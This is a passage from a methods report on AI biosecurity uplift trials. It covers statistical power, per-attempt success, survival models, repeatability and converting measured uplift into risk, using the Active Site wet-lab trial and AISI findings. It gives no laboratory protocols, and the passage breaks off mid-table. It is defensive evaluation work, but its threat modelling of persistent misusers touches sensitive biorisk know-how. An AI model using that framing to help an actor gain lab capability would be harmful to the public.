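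The two studies also offer opposite warnings about how hard a task should be. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, since AI cannot add much to a task that most people manage anyway. In the Active Site trial, hardly anyone in the control group completed the core sequence, and this was the source of its low power. Which warning applies depends on how AI works. With 75 people in each group, a trial would have this much power to detect four invented effects:

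| Effect of AI | Harder task | Power | Easier task | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 percentage points | 5% to 25% | 97% | 50% to 70% | 81% |
| Doubles the success rate | 5% to 10% | 31% | 30% to 60% | 98% |

A hard task is a good choice if AI might turn many beginners into competent workers. If AI only multiplies a small chance of success, a hard task will probably hide the effect. An evaluator who doesn't know which to expect can include tasks of different difficulty. Alternatively, they can follow another suggestion from the pilot and divide a task into segments, so that people can attempt each segment even if they failed the one before.

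### Other laboratory evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has also studied novices. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with non-experts using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). To check the grading, AISI had a selection of AI-generated protocols tried in a laboratory to see whether those with good scores worked in practice. This makes the scores more credible than those from an untested rubric, but the novices were assessed only on written plans, so the result does not show that they could have done the laboratory work themselves.

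Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the same figure as AI making novices "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. An odds ratio of 4.7 supports that wording only if success is rare. If 40% of the control group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean 76% of the AI group did, which is less than double.

Transformer also quotes a finding from AISI's internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. This finding is more relevant, but it doesn't measure uplift without a control group's success rate, because people can sometimes succeed without AI. For example, five people in the Active Site trial completed the core sequence without it. AISI says it studies how using models affects success in laboratory work and hopes to publish more of the results.

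Some laboratory tests assess the model's ideas rather than its user's skill. In *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test how well GPT-5 could propose experiments, analyse the results and improve its proposals. A good result in such a test shows that a model's suggestions can work in a real laboratory. It does not show whether a novice could carry them out, or would have done worse with a search engine.

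There appear to be no published results yet from laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models, so it is still unknown whether newer models would help novices more in the laboratory. There also seems to be no laboratory trial of AI uplift among trained biologists.

### Cost, staff and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the researchers who ran the trial. That falls between METR's rough estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now outscore experts on most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark may cost about as much per useful year as a trial.

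METR considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money. The trial occupied a team of four full-time for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and run a laboratory for eight weeks. Much of this is organisational work, and few people have done it for an AI evaluation. A second trial should be quicker because the team can reuse what it learned.

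Even a quicker trial would not fit a developer's schedule. Developers typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, and four new frontier models came out during this trial. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks for each release in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still track what people can do. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using a large trial to find the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, then turning those points into test questions for later models.

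Testing several models in one trial would lower the cost per model, since METR says most of the expense is fixed and adding a model is straightforward. But dividing the same 150 people among more models would make each group smaller, and the trial already had too little statistical power with two groups. To get the full saving, an evaluator would need to recruit more people or, as in this trial, let one AI group use all the models and give up measuring each model's effect separately.

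A twice-yearly schedule also depends on developers being able to act on a result after release. If a trial finds that a model helps more than expected, a developer that controls access can tighten its safeguards, but one that has published the model's weights (the files needed to run it) cannot take them back. METR says the proposal does not apply to such releases, or to cases where even a few months of added risk would be intolerable. It also advises developers to build and test safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, because good safeguards take months to develop and the model may already be in use when a trial's result arrives.

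## Estimating the chance of success per attempt

The main result of the Active Site trial is the number of people who succeeded within eight weeks. To estimate the chance of success per attempt, an analyst also has to count attempts, including those by people who never succeeded.

### Which attempts to count

Suppose ten participants get up to five attempts each at a process and stop once they succeed. Four succeed, on attempts 1, 2, 2 and 5, and the other six fail all five times. The four make 10 attempts in total and the six make 30, so the success rate is 40% per participant (4/10) and 10% per attempt (4/40).

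An analyst who left out the six participants who did not succeed would divide four successes by ten attempts and get 40% per attempt. (The share of participants who succeeded was also 40%, but only by coincidence.) If the chance per attempt were 40%, about 92% of participants would succeed within five attempts. If it were 10%, about 41% would, which is close to the 40% who did.

Averaging each person's success rate is also wrong, though less obviously. The four successful people have rates of 100%, 50%, 50% and 20%, and the other six have rates of zero, so the average is 22%. The method overstates the rate because anyone who succeeds early by luck stops there and keeps a high rate. Even if everyone had a 10% chance on every attempt, the method would give about 20% on average.

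Dividing all successes by all attempts works well if everyone has the same chance of success. If people's chances differ, those who fail count for more because they make more attempts. Suppose five people always succeed and five never do, and each person stops after one success or five attempts. They produce five successes in 30 attempts, or 17%, although the average person's chance is 50%. Using only first attempts would give the right average, since everyone makes exactly one, but it would not measure learning.

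It is most useful to report how many people made each attempt and how many of them succeeded. For the original ten participants, the results are:

| Attempt | People who made it | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Third | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Fourth | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 7 | 1 | 14% |

### Attempt counts in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues report the median number of "attempts to succeed" for each task. The median was eight in the control group and five in the AI group for measuring out liquids, four and three for growing cells, and two in both groups for the other three tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists "completing tasks with fewer attempts" among the signs that AI helped.

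These medians probably cover only the people who succeeded, although Hong and colleagues do not say so. On each of the three tasks with a median of two attempts, fewer than a fifth of each group succeeded. If the analysts had counted those who failed as needing more attempts than anyone who succeeded, the middle person in each group would have been someone who failed, and there would be no median. This is why Hong and colleagues give no median time to success for these tasks.

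The median number of attempts among people who succeed is weak evidence of the chance of success per attempt. Suppose people can make up to ten attempts. If their chance per attempt is 1%, about 10% will succeed at least once. If it is 5%, about 40% will. But the median successful person succeeds on the fifth attempt in both cases, because successes are spread almost evenly over the ten attempts when each one is unlikely. A median of two on a hard task may therefore mean that few people had time for more than two or three attempts, rather than that each attempt had a good chance of success.

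The median can even rise when AI helps everyone. Suppose five of ten people succeed without AI, on attempts 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. With AI, each of those five succeeds one attempt sooner, and the other five succeed on attempts 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The median among those who succeed rises from three to four.

The missing numbers matter for growing cells, where 34 people in the control group and 24 in the AI group did not succeed. Suppose every successful person made exactly the median number of attempts. The success rate per attempt would then depend on how often the others tried:

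| Attempts by each unsuccessful person | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| None in either group | 25% | 33% |
| Five in both groups | 12% | 19% |
| Ten in both groups | 8% | 13% |
| Three in the control group, ten in the AI group | 16% | 13% |

In the last row, AI appears to reduce success per attempt, although the medians are the same as in the other rows. This could happen if AI encouraged people to keep trying.

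A reader would need the total number of attempts in each group to calculate a simple success rate per attempt. An analyst studying learning would need a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the person, the date, its place in the sequence and the result. The record should also show when each person could first try the task and when they stopped.

The trial's records may not fit this format neatly, because Hong and colleagues scored each submitted sample, not each attempt, as a success or failure. Participants could submit several samples at once, and samples from the same batch are not separate attempts. An attempt that failed before producing a sample may not have been counted.

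### A model of success on each attempt

Statisticians developed survival analysis to study how long patients live, but it works for any event that some people experience sooner than others and some never experience. Here the event is a first success, and someone who "survives" is still trying. Discrete-time survival analysis divides time into separate steps, and each step can be an attempt. It suits data in which many people have the event at the same step, which is common according to *Consistent and robust inference in hazard probability and odds models* (2020).

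The main quantity is the hazard, the chance that the event happens at a given step if it has not happened before. *Differentially Private Regression for Discrete-Time Survival Analysis* (2017) writes it as h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t), where T is the step at which the event happens. The success rates in the first table estimate the hazard for each attempt. Multiplying the corresponding failure rates gives the share of people who failed all five times, 0.90 × 0.78 × 1 × 1 × 0.86, or 60%.

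A model for an uplift trial could relate the hazard to AI access, learning and the person's skill:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b·AI + c·(j − 1) + u

Here h is the chance that a person succeeds on attempt j after failing every earlier one, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The starting level for a typical person without AI is a. The variable AI is 1 for people with access and 0 for everyone else, so b is the effect of AI. The improvement after each failure is c, and u is the difference between this person's skill and a typical person's.

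Suppose a typical person without AI has a 5% chance of success on the first attempt, each failure raises the odds of success on the next attempt by 20%, and AI doubles the odds. Without AI, the chance grows to about 10% by the fifth attempt, and 31% of such people succeed within five attempts. With AI, the chance grows from 9.5% to 18%, and 52% succeed.

This formula assumes that people learn the same amount from each failure. A more flexible model, which *Positive-Unlabelled Survival Data Analysis* (2020) credits to Singer and Willett, has a separate baseline level for each attempt. It can describe a large improvement after the first failure and none after that, but the levels for later attempts will be uncertain if few people make them. An analyst who thinks AI helps people learn from mistakes can also let c differ between the groups.

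To fit such a model, the analyst gives each attempt its own row of data. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) similarly converted the records of 299 patients into 1,215 rows, one for each period in which a patient was observed, and kept all 96 deaths in the data. The ten invented participants would have 40 rows, four of which would record successes.

Someone who leaves after three failures contributes three rows of data. The model assumes their chance of success on a fourth attempt would have matched that of similar people who stayed. If people tend to leave because their work is going badly, the model will overestimate how many would have succeeded.

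Hong and colleagues made a similar assumption when they analysed time to success. They estimated that half of the control group had succeeded at growing cells by day 45 and half of the AI group by day 31. Unlike the median attempt counts, these figures account for people who never succeeded. But a shorter time could come from fewer attempts or from quicker ones, and participants divided their days among several tasks.

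Leaving people's skill out of the estimate can hide learning. Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance on every attempt, the other half has a 10% chance, and nobody improves. The success rate is 30% on the first attempt but only 13% on the fifth, because most of the skilled people have succeeded and stopped. The rate could fall even if people were learning quite quickly.

The same process can bias comparisons between the groups on later attempts. Randomization makes the groups similar at the start, but if AI helps many people succeed early, those still trying in the AI group may be weaker on average than those still trying in the control group. The share of each whole group that has succeeded by a given attempt avoids this problem, so an analyst should report it alongside b.

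Including u in the model does not fully solve the problem when everyone stops after one success, because the data then contain little information to separate learning from differences in skill. The answer depends partly on how the analyst assumes skill is distributed. Attempts made after a first success would help to separate learning from skill.

### Several attempts by the same person

Suppose 20 people each make ten attempts, even if they succeed early, and 40 of the 200 attempts succeed. If all the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 20% success rate would run from about 15% to 26%. But four people might have succeeded every time while the other 16 always failed. The result would then be four capable people out of 20, with an interval from about 6% to 44%.

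The first interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for which attempts were made by the same person. Most real data fall between these two cases. The number of independent attempts that would be equally informative is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of attempts per person and r is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. If r is 0.3, the 200 attempts are as informative as about 54 independent ones, and the interval is roughly 9% to 31%.

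Giving each attempt its own row in a survival model can be valid. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020), which uses the method to study when people answer web surveys, explains that the rows need only be conditionally independent. Each row covers someone who has not yet succeeded, so the model already accounts for earlier failures. This works for people who stop at their first success, provided the model correctly describes how the chance of success changes between attempts. It doesn't cover people who continue after succeeding, or several samples from one batch.

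An analyst can deal with the remaining dependence by giving each person a skill term, as in the formula, or by resampling people. To resample, a computer draws participants at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each person's attempts together. It recalculates the result for thousands of such lists to measure how much the result varies. Resampling individual attempts instead would break the link between attempts by the same person and produce the same narrow interval as before.

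Results on different tasks are also linked. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus. This raised the share of the control group they expected to succeed at both from 22% to 32%.

### When success is rare

If all 20 independent attempts fail, the estimated success rate is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)^20. This equals 5% when p is 13.9%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end, which raises the bound to 16.8%.

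The bound shrinks slowly as the number of failures grows:

| Independent attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answers.

Twenty failures in a trial do not rule out a high chance of success for an actor who can keep trying. At the upper bound of 14% per attempt, that actor has about a 78% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The bound is weaker if the 20 attempts came from a few people. If four people each failed five times, and each person either always succeeds or always fails, the 20 attempts count as only four failures, and up to 53% of similar people might be able to do the task.

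The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with numbers this small. For 20 attempts, it gives an interval from zero to zero if none succeed and from −5% to 15% if one does. An exact interval avoids this by using the probability of each possible number of successes instead of a bell-curve approximation. For one success in 20 attempts, it runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Hong and colleagues used Wilson intervals for the success rate in each group and Koopman intervals for risk ratios, both of which work better with small counts than the textbook formula.

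If the control group has no successes, the risk ratio is undefined, however well the AI group does. An evaluator can still report the risk difference and both counts. Suppose none of 20 independent attempts succeeds without AI and three of 20 succeed with it. If AI had no effect, all three successes would fall in the AI group by chance about 12% of the time.

Partial pooling, which Hong and colleagues used to combine their five tasks, can also help when success is rare. Suppose other surrogate tasks suggest an average success rate of 10%, and the analyst gives that evidence the weight of two successes in 20 attempts. After 20 failures on a new task, the combined estimate is two in 40, or 5%, which is more believable than zero. Its upper bound is about 12%.

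However, the combined estimate will be too high if the new task is much harder than the others. With only a few tasks, it is also difficult to know how much tasks vary, and so how much weight to give the others. Reporting the estimate with and without pooling shows how much it depends on the other tasks.

### Recoding one task's notebooks

Evaluators can also calculate a success rate for one stage of a task. In the trial's DNA-assembly task, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 people succeeded. Dividing 12 by 56 gives 21%, so it seems that most people had a sound approach and then failed at the hands-on work.

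Rodriguez and colleagues checked this in November 2026 by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people coded as correct had requested other materials as well, and some had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person according to what they did in their last attempt. By this measure, only 29 people had used a workable approach:

| People in the AI group | First coding | Recoding |
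|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Counted as having a sound approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a sound approach | 21% | 41% |

The recoding is evidence that many people failed before their manual skill could determine the result. It also shows why evaluators should record what participants used as well as what they asked for. The original analysis of progress through the tasks counted a correct request as a step, so it may have overstated how far some people got.

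Finding this kind of error takes a lot of work because it means searching hundreds of pages for wrong AI advice, a difficulty METR had already named as a problem for future trials. Knowing who succeeded can also influence the people coding the notebooks. Where possible, evaluators should hide the results from these coders, have two of them code each notebook separately, and report how often they agree.

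Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate could be 41%, but they acknowledge that the people with unworkable approaches might have failed anyway. The 29 people who found a workable approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If the other 31 had been given a workable approach and all still failed, the success rate among the 60 would have stayed at 20%. If they had done as well as the 29, it would have risen to 41%. The sample is also small, and 12 successes among 29 people give a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%.

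Using only the last attempt could push the rate up. Suppose someone tried a workable approach, made a hands-on mistake and then switched to an approach that could not work. The recoding would leave this person out of the 29 despite their hands-on failure. People who succeeded are always included, because their approach worked. The 41% is also a rate per person, so the rate per attempt would be lower if some of the 29 tried a workable approach several times.

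None of this changes the estimate of uplift. On this task, 12 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 14 of 76 without it, regardless of where the others failed. The recoded counts cover only the AI group, so they can't be used to compare people with and without AI.

Even if the control group were recoded in the same way, the stage-by-stage rates would not be a fair comparison, because AI may affect who finds a workable approach and so the people who reach the hands-on stage may differ between the groups. For example, only people who had succeeded at growing cells could attempt the trial's virus task. Nine people in the control group and 14 in the AI group succeeded at it. That is 12% and 18% of everyone in each group, a risk ratio of 1.54. Among those who had succeeded at growing cells, it is 21% and 26%, a ratio of 1.23. The second ratio leaves out any benefit from AI in getting more people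 through the earlier task.

Stage-by-stage rates can still suggest what to test next. In a later trial with a harmless surrogate task, evaluators could give randomly chosen participants a workable approach at the start. Because the choice would be random, comparing these participants with everyone else who began the task would show how much difference a workable approach makes.

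## Estimating repeatability

When participants stop at their first success, their records don't show whether they could succeed again. Someone who fails twice and then succeeds may have learned the process and be able to repeat it at will, or may have had a one-in-three chance on every attempt and be likely to fail next time. To measure process reliability, evaluators have to ask people to repeat the task after they succeed.

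### Repeating the task after a success

Evaluators can let participants practise a harmless surrogate task until they succeed or run out of time, then ask for a fixed number of scored repeats. Each repeat has to start from the beginning with fresh materials, and an abandoned repeat counts as a failure. Even one repeat is informative. If 20 of 100 people succeed on their first attempt, those 20 should produce about four successes on a second attempt if everyone has a 20% chance each time, but 20 successes if a fifth of the people can always do the task and the rest never can.

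The first success can't count as one of the repeats, because only people who have already succeeded once attempt them. Someone with a 50% chance per attempt has a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three new repeats. If the evaluator counted the first success and asked for only two more, the chance of passing would double to 25%.

Fixing the number of repeats in advance prevents a similar error. The same person has a 3% chance of succeeding in all five repeats, but if she can keep going for 20 attempts, she has a 25% chance of five successes in a row at some point.

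The timing of the repeats also affects the result. If everyone starts them in the same week, people who succeeded early will have had longer to practise, which favours the AI group if AI speeds up the first success. This extra practice time is a real advantage for an actor with a deadline, but evaluators can exclude it by having each person start the repeats a set number of days after their own first success.

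The task has to be easy enough for a reasonable number of people to complete it once and go on to repeat it. Only nine people completed the core sequence in the Active Site trial, so asking them to do it again would have produced very little data. Growing cells would have been a better choice, since 95 people succeeded at it.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

NIST (1994), the US standards institute, defines repeatability as how closely successive measurements of the same thing agree when they are made with the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely the results agree when some of those conditions change, and NIST says a valid statement of reproducibility has to specify which ones.

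AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes "intermediate precision" conditions, which fall between repeatability and reproducibility. The procedure and location stay the same, but the measurements cover a long time and the operators or equipment may change. An actor who had to repeat a process over several months in one place would be working under conditions like these.

In an uplift study, an attempt at the task corresponds to a measurement, and the participant corresponds to the observer. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) uses the plural "same operators" in its definition of *repeatability condition of measurement*, so the term can also cover a team whose members stay the same. The evaluator's instruments also add some variation, which the evaluator can detect by scoring the same sample twice.

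ISO (1994), the international standards organisation, names the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the environment and the passage of time as sources of variation. It expects results to vary more between different operators or equipment than when one operator repeats a measurement on the same equipment within a short time. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO, 2025) describes ISO's basic method for estimating repeatability and reproducibility.

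An invented process shows how much the conditions matter. Participants make 105 units of a product on average, and an attempt succeeds if it makes at least 100. The standard deviation is 3 units between one person's attempts on the same day, 4 between days, 12 between people and 6 between laboratories. If these sources are independent, their squares add up, so one person's results over many days have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. With bell-shaped variation, the success rates would be:

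| Attempts compared | Standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One average person on one average day | 3 | 95% |
| One average person on different days | 5 | 84% |
| Different people in one laboratory | 13 | 65% |
| Different people in different laboratories | 14.3 | 64% |

An evaluator who ran every repeat in one afternoon would conclude that the average person succeeds 95% of the time, but the rate over several months is 84%.

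To separate these sources, a study needs many people across more than one laboratory, each making at least two attempts a day on more than one day. If each person makes only one attempt a day, the analyst can't tell variation between days from variation within a day. Novices learn and forget between sessions, so the analyst should check whether results rise or fall over time before treating differences between days as random.

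The Active Site trial took place at one site, so it does not show how much results vary between laboratories. Hong and colleagues note that the two groups worked in separate spaces. If one space had been better than the other, the resulting difference in performance would have looked like an effect of AI.

### How many successes in a row are enough

To show with 95% confidence that a person's chance of success per attempt exceeds some level p, an evaluator can require success in all of n independent attempts. If the person's true chance is p or lower, the probability of that result is at most p^n, so n must be large enough that p^n is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is log(0.05) / log(p), rounded up. For p = 80%, the ratio is 13.4, so the person needs 14 successes and no failures.

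| Claim about per-attempt success | Successes needed in a row | Chance of this run if p is exactly at the limit | Chance of this run if p is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 77% |
| Above 80% | 14 | 4.4% | 49% |
| Above 90% | 29 | 4.7% | 23% |

Three successes in three attempts show only that the success rate per attempt is above 37%. A person has a better than even chance of succeeding three times out of three only if that rate exceeds 79%, and the evaluator needs 13 successes in a row to show that it does.

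The last column of the table shows the drawback of allowing no failures. Someone who succeeds on 95% of attempts will fail the test for "above 80%" about half the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of repeats from 14 to 22, but the same person would pass 70% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the rule before the first repeat.

These numbers are valid only if the repeats are independent. Fourteen successes in one afternoon, with one batch of materials, may be much weaker evidence than 14 successes on different days. The evaluator must also have chosen the person beforehand. If 20 people each have a 50% chance per attempt and make five repeats, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will succeed all five times.

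Few studies would have the resources for 29 repeats per person, but comparing two groups doesn't require proof that any individual is reliable. The evaluator can compare the percentage of people in each group who succeed three times out of three. If the true figures are 20% without AI and 40% with it, a trial with about 80 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would involve up to 480 scored repeats, plus the practice beforehand.

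### The beta-binomial model

To predict how many people will succeed every time, an analyst needs to know how much their chances of success differ. In the beta-binomial model, each person has a fixed chance of success, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%. The average success rate, m, and the within-person correlation, r, determine the curve. The correlation is 0 if everyone has the same chance and 1 if everyone either always succeeds or always fails.

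With m = 50% and r = 0, the chance of three successes out of three is 12.5%, as for three coin tosses. For r above 0, the calculation uses two quantities:

- a = m(1 − r)/r
- b = (1 − m)(1 − r)/r

Someone who has succeeded on all s repeats so far has a (a + s)/(a + b + s) chance of succeeding on the next. If m and r are both 0.5, then a and b are also 0.5. The chance of success is then 50% on the first repeat, 75% on the second for those who passed the first, and 83% on the third for those who passed both, so the chance of passing all three is 31%. The chance rises with each repeat, even though nobody has improved, because weaker people have already failed and those who remain are better on average.

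Two repeats per person are enough to estimate r. Among people who pass the first repeat, the share who also pass the second should be m + r(1 − m). If half of all repeats succeed (m = 0.5) and 75% of those who pass the first repeat pass the second, r is 0.5.

The next table shows how r changes the uplift. In each case, the first number is for people without AI and the second is for people with it.

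| Invented case | Success per attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a group is alike (r = 0 in both) | 25% to 50% | 58% to 88% | 1.6% to 12.5% |
| People differ (r = 0.5 in both) | 25% to 50% | 40% to 69% | 12% to 31% |
| AI widens the differences (r from 0 to 0.5) | 50% to 50% | 88% to 69% | 12.5% to 31% |
| AI narrows the differences (r from 0.5 to 0.2) | 40% to 50% | 58% to 80% | 22% to 20% |

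In the first two cases, AI has the same effect on success per attempt but different effects on reliability. An analyst who assumed that everyone was alike when r was 0.5 would overstate the risk ratio and understate the risk difference. They would report that AI multiplied the rate of three successes by 8 and raised it by 11 percentage points, when it actually multiplied the rate by 2.7 and raised it by 20 points.

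In the third case, a study of single attempts would find no uplift, even though AI more than doubled the share of people who succeed every time. In the fourth, AI raises the average success rate and makes at least one success much more likely, but slightly fewer people succeed in all three attempts.

The model is less dependable when an analyst uses short runs to predict long ones. With m and r both at 0.5, it predicts that 18% of people will succeed ten times out of ten. In another group, a quarter of the people might always succeed, a quarter might never succeed, and half might have an even chance on each attempt. That group has the same m and r, and the same 31% rate of three successes out of three, but 25% of its members would succeed ten times out of ten. An evaluator whose threat model requires ten successes should test longer runs.

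### The closest evidence from laboratory trials

No published uplift trial appears to have had participants repeat a whole laboratory process after succeeding at it. The Active Site trial came closest on two of its tasks.

For growing cells, which required three satisfactory rounds in a row, Hong and colleagues also recorded how many people completed at least one. The standard for the first round was lower than for the second and third:

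| Growing cells | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| At least one satisfactory round | 49 of 76 (64%) | 58 of 77 (75%) |
| Three in a row | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| Share of those with one round who completed three | 86% | 91% |

Most people who completed one round went on to complete three, so for many of them the first success was probably not a fluke. The AI group led by about 11 percentage points after one round and 14 after three, so most of its advantage was already present after the first. AI may also have improved people's chances of completing all three rounds once they had completed one (91% with AI, 86% without), but the difference is small, and the people who completed one round with AI may not have been comparable with those who did so without it.

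Each of these rounds continued with the cells from the round before instead of starting from the beginning, so the rounds were not repeats of the process. If a failed round broke a run of passes, participants could start a new run, as often as time allowed. A person with a 50% chance of passing each round has a 12.5% chance of passing the first three, but a 58% chance of passing three in a row at some point in 12 rounds.

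The liquid-measuring task came closer to the scientific definition of repeatability. Participants prepared a series of 15 samples, and Hong and colleagues set separate limits for accuracy and for variation between replicates. Replicates could have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of at most 5%.

About 78% of the control group and 82% of the AI group eventually met both limits. Half of the AI group had done so by about day two, and half of the control group by about day three. This difference in timing was significant in one statistical test, but not in a comparison of average times over the whole trial. These results suggest that most novices can learn to perform a simple manual operation consistently, with or without AI. However, the limit on variation applied within one submission, so someone who passed after seven failures might have failed the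 next time. The results also do not establish that novices could consistently complete a process that combines many operations.

The trial's statistical models provide only indirect evidence about repeatability. Including each participant's skill improved their predictions, raising the probability they gave to each actual outcome by about 7% on average, but the models covered success across five different tasks rather than repeated attempts at one.

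The Los Alamos pilot contains a few true repeats of one stage. Participants received a second attempt only if the first had failed, so nobody repeated the whole exercise after completing it. But Romero-Severson and colleagues' table of individual results shows that three people passed the first day, failed the second day and then started again from the beginning. All three passed the first day again. This is some evidence that the stage is repeatable, but three successes are compatible with a wide range of success rates, and an expert had given guidance before the second attempt.

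### When first success and reliability move apart

AI could help people succeed once without making them reliable. A model might suggest several approaches until one works, without the user ever learning which details mattered. Its advice might also change between conversations, so someone who asks again follows a different procedure. If AI instead mainly helped people who could already do the task keep better records and notice small mistakes, they would succeed more consistently, but the number of people who ever succeed might not change.

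A repeat-after-success design can distinguish these effects. Suppose 40 out of 100 people in the control group succeed at least once during practice, and 20 succeed in all three scored repeats. If the figures in an AI group of the same size are 60 and 20, AI has raised first success without raising reliability. If they are 40 and 35, it has raised only reliability. If they are 60 and 35, it has raised both. Chance could produce some of these differences, so the report should include a confidence interval for each.

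It is also useful to look at the results of each repeat in order. If the success rate rises from the first repeat to the third in the same people, they are probably still learning. A lower rate on the first repeat than on later ones might mean that people needed to relearn the task after a break. Comparing the two groups repeat by repeat would show whether AI changes how quickly people learn or relearn the task.

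The DNA assembly task in the Active Site trial produced a pattern that resembles first success without reliability. Participants had to make two different products to succeed. In the AI group, 22 people made at least one product to a looser standard, and 12 made both to the full standard. The corresponding numbers in the control group were 18 and 14. So 55% of those who got partway with AI finished the task, compared with 78% of those who got partway without it.

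This is weak evidence. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large between the two percentages would still appear about 19% of the time. The full standard also required greater accuracy, so some people may have made both products but not accurately enough. The results for growing cells point slightly the other way, since a larger share of the AI group went on from one round to three.

### When AI access ends

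In some threat models, an actor could lose access to AI, for example because a developer closes their account. It then matters whether people who succeed repeatedly with AI could also do so without it. To find out, evaluators can randomly choose half of the AI group to lose access before the final repeats. Suppose that 40% of those who keep AI succeed three times out of three, compared with 30% of those who lose it and 20% of the control group. Half of the gain would then remain after losing access. Evaluators also have to decide whether people who lose access may keep their notes and saved conversations, since a real actor probably would.

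No published study appears to have measured how well novices retain laboratory skills after they lose access to AI. The nearest evidence comes from other fields and doesn't involve laboratory work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the least encouraging result for lasting skill. In its first experiment, people with AI solved more of the first 12 fraction problems than the control group and gave up less often. After the researchers removed the AI, this group solved 57% of the problems, a lower rate than the control group's, and skipped more of them. Participant selection may explain part of the gap. The researchers excluded people who could not solve basic problems, but someone in the AI group could have passed by submitting the AI's answers. The researchers designed a second experiment to address this.

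In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. In the third, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Because people chose whether to ask, the weaker ones may have asked more often, so the gap does not show that AI reduced anyone's skill. People's performance with AI also overestimated how well they did alone afterwards. An evaluator who tested reliability only with AI available could likewise overestimate people's unaided skill.

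*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a randomized experiment. Participants worked on a problem, some of them with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Those with less education did modestly better on the questions if they had used AI earlier, and neither education group showed signs of harm. But the questions came right after the task, and the paper describes the result as short-run performance, not durable skill.

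These experiments have conflicting results on whether AI leaves people better or worse off once it is taken away, and manual skill may not follow either pattern. Someone who carries out a procedure ten times with AI still practises it each time, which may not be true of someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem. A laboratory study would need to retest people after several weeks to measure how much of the skill they keep.

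## From measured uplift to a judgement of risk

Even if a trial shows that AI raises novices' success rate by ten percentage points, that result alone doesn't determine whether a developer should restrict the model. The decision also depends on who might misuse the model, how many of them would try, what a success could lead to and how much added risk is acceptable. Developers have written thresholds for making this decision, and researchers have tried to convert trial results into a yearly probability of disaster.

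### Which measure suits which actor

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying three numbers: the attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. The chance of success has to be for the same unit the analyst counts, whether that is an attempt or an actor. Suppose ten actors each make up to ten attempts, stop if they succeed and have a 5% chance each time. About four of them will succeed. An analyst who multiplied the 100 possible attempts by the 40% chance that an actor succeeds within ten attempts would wrongly expect 40 successes.

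AI might also increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would not otherwise have tried. A trial can't measure this because its organisers recruit the participants.

An actor who needs only one success can discard the failures, as the home baker did with her bad loaves. This is the argument for measuring success within a budget. Romero-Severson and colleagues reason this way when they base the size of a trial on an actor's persistence.

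The argument on the other side is that retrying is seldom free. Attempts take time and money, and each one might attract the attention of the police. Suppose AI doubles success per attempt (p) from 5% to 10%, and an actor keeps trying until they succeed or a failure ends the effort. If d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the effort, the chance of eventual success is p / (p + (1 − p)d):

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
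|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 points |
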